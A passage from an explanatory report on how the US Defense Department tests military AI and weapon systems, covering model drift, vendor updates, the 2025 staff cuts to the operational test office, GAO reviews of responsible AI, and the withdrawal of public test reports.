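The right response depends on what has gone wrong. If the number of night images rises sharply, it may be enough to alert the analysts while testers label more of those images. If video freezes, the unit in the example should switch the detector off and search the images by hand. A weapon crew should disengage its system sooner than an image-sorting unit would, because a weapon system's mistakes are harder to reverse.

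Going back to an earlier version helps when an update caused the problem. It does little to fix drift, since a detector trained before winter will probably perform badly in snow whichever version the unit uses. The old version may also have a security flaw that the update fixed. Units need to practise switching back beforehand, because an old model may no longer work with new camera software.

The vendor of a commercial model may control when it is updated. According to a summary of NSPM-11 by the technology reseller Carahsoft, agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no vendor can modify, degrade or disable a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. The unit with the hypothetical assistant would then have time to test an update before it took effect, if the contract also let the unit keep the old version in the meantime.

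Kapusta and colleagues recommend reassessing a system at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies an unexpected risk. Under the counter-drone memo, however, services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This rule avoids wasteful repetition for hardware but is hard to apply to a learned model. A manager could argue that nothing material has changed because the retrained detector has the same camera, software and purpose. Testers would need to run the detector on the 60 night images to discover the change.

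## Whether independent testers can still check the results

Developers and programme offices both gain from good test results, because the developer may win the next contract and the programme office keeps its schedule and budget. These incentives can affect the reported figures even if nobody lies. For example, a programme manager who says that a retrained model needs no new tests may be right, but skipping the tests also saves the programme time and money.

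Suppose a drone with the invented vehicle detector flies past 300 vehicles in a test. The detector finds 255 of them, or 85%, and the requirement is 90%. The programme office then notices that dust covered the lens in 30 of the encounters, and that the detector found only five vehicles in those. It leaves the 30 encounters out, which raises the score to 250 out of 270, or 93%, and the detector passes. Leaving them out is reasonable if crews will always clean the lens before a flight, but if dust is normal where the unit will fly, the detector should have failed. An independent tester who has the raw results can see that the encounters were left out and question the decision.

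Congress created the operational test office in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross recalled this history in an August 2026 letter to Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

The office has the most power before a test begins, because the director can hold up a major weapon programme by rejecting a weak test plan. After the test, the director can only report, and full production does not depend on a favourable report. The Secretary of Defense could read that a weapon is ineffective and buy it anyway, although Congress would have the same report and could refuse to fund the purchase. The office's influence therefore depends on having staff who can recognise a weak plan and on others reading its reports.

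### The cuts of May 2025

Hegseth ordered the cuts on 27 May 2025 in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The memo limited the office to 15 military staff and 30 civilians, at most one of them from the Senior Executive Service (the government's top civilian grades). It also ended all contractor support within seven days.

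GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June 2026, examines what followed. The number of authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. GAO breaks down most of them by area:

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
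| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total in the breakdown | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The posts in the first column add up to 37 fewer than 126. The missing posts may have belonged to units that the office abolished. Cyber assessment regained nearly all its posts, while land warfare still had about a quarter of its posts.

Press reports give other starting figures because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 94 people, 82 civilian and 12 military, and cited an official who called the cut more than 50%. That fits a cut from 94 people to the memo's limit of 45, which covered both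 civilian and military staff. The 45 posts that GAO counted in January 2026 are all civilian, so they match the memo's limit only by coincidence.

The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173 in fiscal 2025, after holding between 237 and 266 from fiscal 2021 to 2024. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing, merged with others or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. Fewer than 92 active programmes therefore lost scrutiny. Even with the shorter list, the office had 3.8 programmes for each authorised civilian post in January 2026, up from 2.1 before the staff cuts, and some of those posts are administrative.

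Coverage is lowest for efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a pathway for prototyping and fielding equipment quickly. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such efforts, or 14%, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. The action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that the services could use the pathway to avoid operational and live fire testing. These figures exclude the software pathway, which the hypothetical detector would probably use.

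Action officers also said that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months because the cancelled contract included the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that manages the data. Without the raw data, they could not have checked a decision such as leaving out the dusty encounters. They also had fewer secure rooms for classified work. The office lost its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly level with a two-star general. Their rank had helped persuade the services to listen to the office.

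GAO concluded that these changes raise the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability, survivability or lethality. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) points out that GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault. Auditors would struggle to find an undocumented fault within a year, because the people who might have documented it had left. Much of the evidence comes from action officers, who have an interest in asking for more staff, but the lost posts and the interruption in access to data do not depend on their opinions.

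### What happened to AI staff and guidance

The reorganisation abolished the directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times. It was the directorate most likely to employ the office's AI specialists, but GAO's breakdown does not count them separately, so it is unclear how many the office had or lost.

The 2024 manual is still in force, but it is unclear who will now write the guidebooks and worked examples that the office promised, or the test procedures that are still missing for generative AI. The rebuilt cyber staff could help with attacks that reach a model through a network, but judging whether test images are adequate requires different knowledge. For example, an action officer who has never worked with learned models might approve a plan that takes the invented detector's training and test images from the same flights, which would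 inflate its score.

### The department's reasons and the replies

Hegseth wrote in his memo that an internal review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that slowed the delivery of weapons. Some duplication is plausible, since several other offices also help with testing, and GAO agrees that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But a service's test agency belongs to the service that wants the weapon, so a second assessment from outside the service is useful even when it repeats some work.

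Limiting the office to the work required by statute also affects AI more than it affects ships and aircraft, because most small AI tools fall only under the department's own rules. Under that limit, the office could keep checking a new fighter but stop checking the detector that picks its targets, if the department bought the detector separately.

According to the memo, the department will also save more than $300 million a year. Assuming each of the 96 lost civilian posts cost $250,000 a year, cutting them would save $24 million, or about 8% of that total. The rest would have to come from elsewhere in the budget, such as contractor support. Warren and Norcross asked the department who had calculated the savings and how.

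The department's broadest argument is speed. In November 2025 Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that accepting more risk in buying weapons would reduce the danger to troops who would otherwise wait years for them. The argument is weakest for faults that only a deliberate test would reveal, such as a detector missing trucks painted in a certain pattern, because troops would face that risk without knowing it.

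Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". Warren and Norcross quoted a former Trump official who doubted that "a couple of handfuls of people" could do everything the law requires. They asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They also asked whether the services or defence companies had helped choose which programmes left the oversight list, which would have given those organisations influence over their own oversight.

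Congress as a whole has been more restrained. Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties, and to provide for support from research centres such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. A statement accompanying a separate spending law asked for a report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing. The office had not sent the report by May 2026. According to Lebanon24's *The Pentagon withholds weapons test reports*, an Arabic summary of an article in the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two thirds for 2027. That seems to conflict with Section 904, but the law sets no minimum amount, so the Secretary can argue that a small request is enough.

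In June, GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier efforts, whether the director has enough authority over staffing, and whether the department needs its own store of test data. It made no formal recommendations. The director's office was analysing its workforce and workload at the time.

### Whether testing is what causes the delays

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), a review of testing policy, supports attributing late deliveries to unrealistic plans, although programme offices often blame the problems that testers find. Programmes frequently begin with such plans, which include optimistic assumptions about how the system will perform in tests. When testing reveals the shortfall, costs rise and schedules slip. On this account, a programme that tests less still has the faults but learns about them later.

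GAO based its call for earlier and repeated testing on the methods of companies that develop complex products quickly. These companies also use *digital twins*, which are detailed virtual copies of a product. The department's policies for software and urgent purchases include some of these practices. Its policies for major weapons and middle-tier efforts, which account for most spending on weapons, largely lack them. GAO found that the acquisition and test strategies of the programmes it examined largely lacked them too.

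According to a later GAO presentation, the department rejected only one of the 13 recommendations, the one asking the Navy to require agreements on how users would give feedback during testing. But Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the department and the services had not yet addressed any of the 13.

In another memo in November 2025, Hegseth ordered the department to modernise its test infrastructure, reduce test oversight and streamline test requirements. GAO had already finished its analysis and did not assess these changes. Better infrastructure could help testers work in short cycles. But early involvement takes more of their time, since they have to help plan a programme as well as test its product. The letter from Warren and Norcross indicates that the services are also reducing their own test capabilities.

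### The review of responsible AI

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, describes CDAO's responsible AI division, which helps programmes apply the department's ethical principles and tenets. The division does not test systems independently, and CDAO's main job is to spread the use of AI. CDAO used to report directly to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) explains that an August 2025 memo moved it under the under secretary for research and engineering, with the aim of driving adoption.

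GAO found that 29 of the 64 efforts (45%) in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026. The count does not distinguish more important efforts from less important ones. Military Times reports that seven of the division's ten posts were vacant, and that officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill them while CDAO was restructuring.

The department's working council on responsible AI also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. Four organisations within the department said more collaboration could have eased problems they had during the gap. GAO recommended giving the council a charter that sets its duties and meeting schedule, and addressing the division's staffing. The department agreed to both recommendations but had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

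The review also offers a rare view of individual projects. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR, gives some of the less reassuring answers:

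| Answer | Officials, out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not align with the tenets | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment | 3 |

Identifying risks can be a good sign, because it shows that a team looked for them. The answers about monitoring are more worrying. The 2024 manual requires a monitoring plan, so a manager should know the answer well before fielding. But some of the projects were at an early stage, and their managers may not have decided yet. The tenets come from a memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, distinguished that from a binding instruction.

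The survey cannot show how common these problems are. Its ten projects are fewer than 3% of the 378 uses of AI the department had reported by February 2026, and GAO did not choose them at random. Even in a random sample, three answers out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The officials were also describing their own projects, and the survey did not measure whether the AI worked, so an official could report that a detector fully aligned with the tenets even if it missed half the trucks.

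### The removal of public test reports

By 31 July 2026 the operational test office had removed all its unclassified annual reports, covering 25 years, from its public website. Readers now need a common access card, the department's staff identity card, to see them, according to Military Times.

A defence official told Federal News Network that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of US military weaknesses. The concern is reasonable in principle, because software can connect details across thousands of pages much faster than a person can. For example, one report might mention that a sensor fails in heat, and another that a missile depends on that sensor. But removing old reports does little to prevent this, because foreign intelligence services have had years to copy them. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says on its website that it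 has put the annual reports and oversight lists in a public archive. Critics also told Responsible Statecraft that some direct links to the reports still worked. The security argument is stronger for future reports, which nobody has copied yet.

Warren and Norcross object on legal grounds. Under Section 139 of Title 10, if the director's annual report is classified or controlled, the director must also send Congress a version that is unclassified and needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls". The two lawmakers argue that Congress has always intended the public to see that version. The passage they quote supports them only in part, since it requires the director to send the report to Congress and does not mention a website. But it is odd to require an access card for a report that needs no controls on its distribution. Military Times refers to a legal obligation to publish the reports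 online but does not name the law.

Restricting these reports is not a new idea. The Biden administration tried to do so and reversed course under public pressure, according to Lebanon24.

The annual report on 2025 testing gave outsiders detailed results. Only one of three tests of the Navy's AARGM-ER missile against simulated air defences succeeded, and the office judged a new jamming system unsuitable for operations, mainly because it doubted the system's reliability. FlightGlobal's *US Navy aviation programmes face persistent challenges, DOT&E reports* could publish both findings and name the systems. Journalists could also compare reports from year to year to see whether the department had fixed a fault.

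Without new public reports, outsiders cannot check whether the office considered a test adequate, whether it found a weapon effective, or whether a programme deployed the weapon despite a poor result. If the oversight lists stay restricted, they also cannot tell which programmes the office has stopped overseeing. Outsiders lose less information about AI than about missiles, because detailed public results for named AI systems were already rare. But the annual report was one of the few places where the public might have learned that a military AI system had failed an independent test.

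Members of Congress can still receive the reports, and the removal does not change the director's duty to send them. It is unclear whether the department answered the letter's 26 questions by the 26 August deadline or has since restored any of the reports. The next annual report is due by 31 January 2027.
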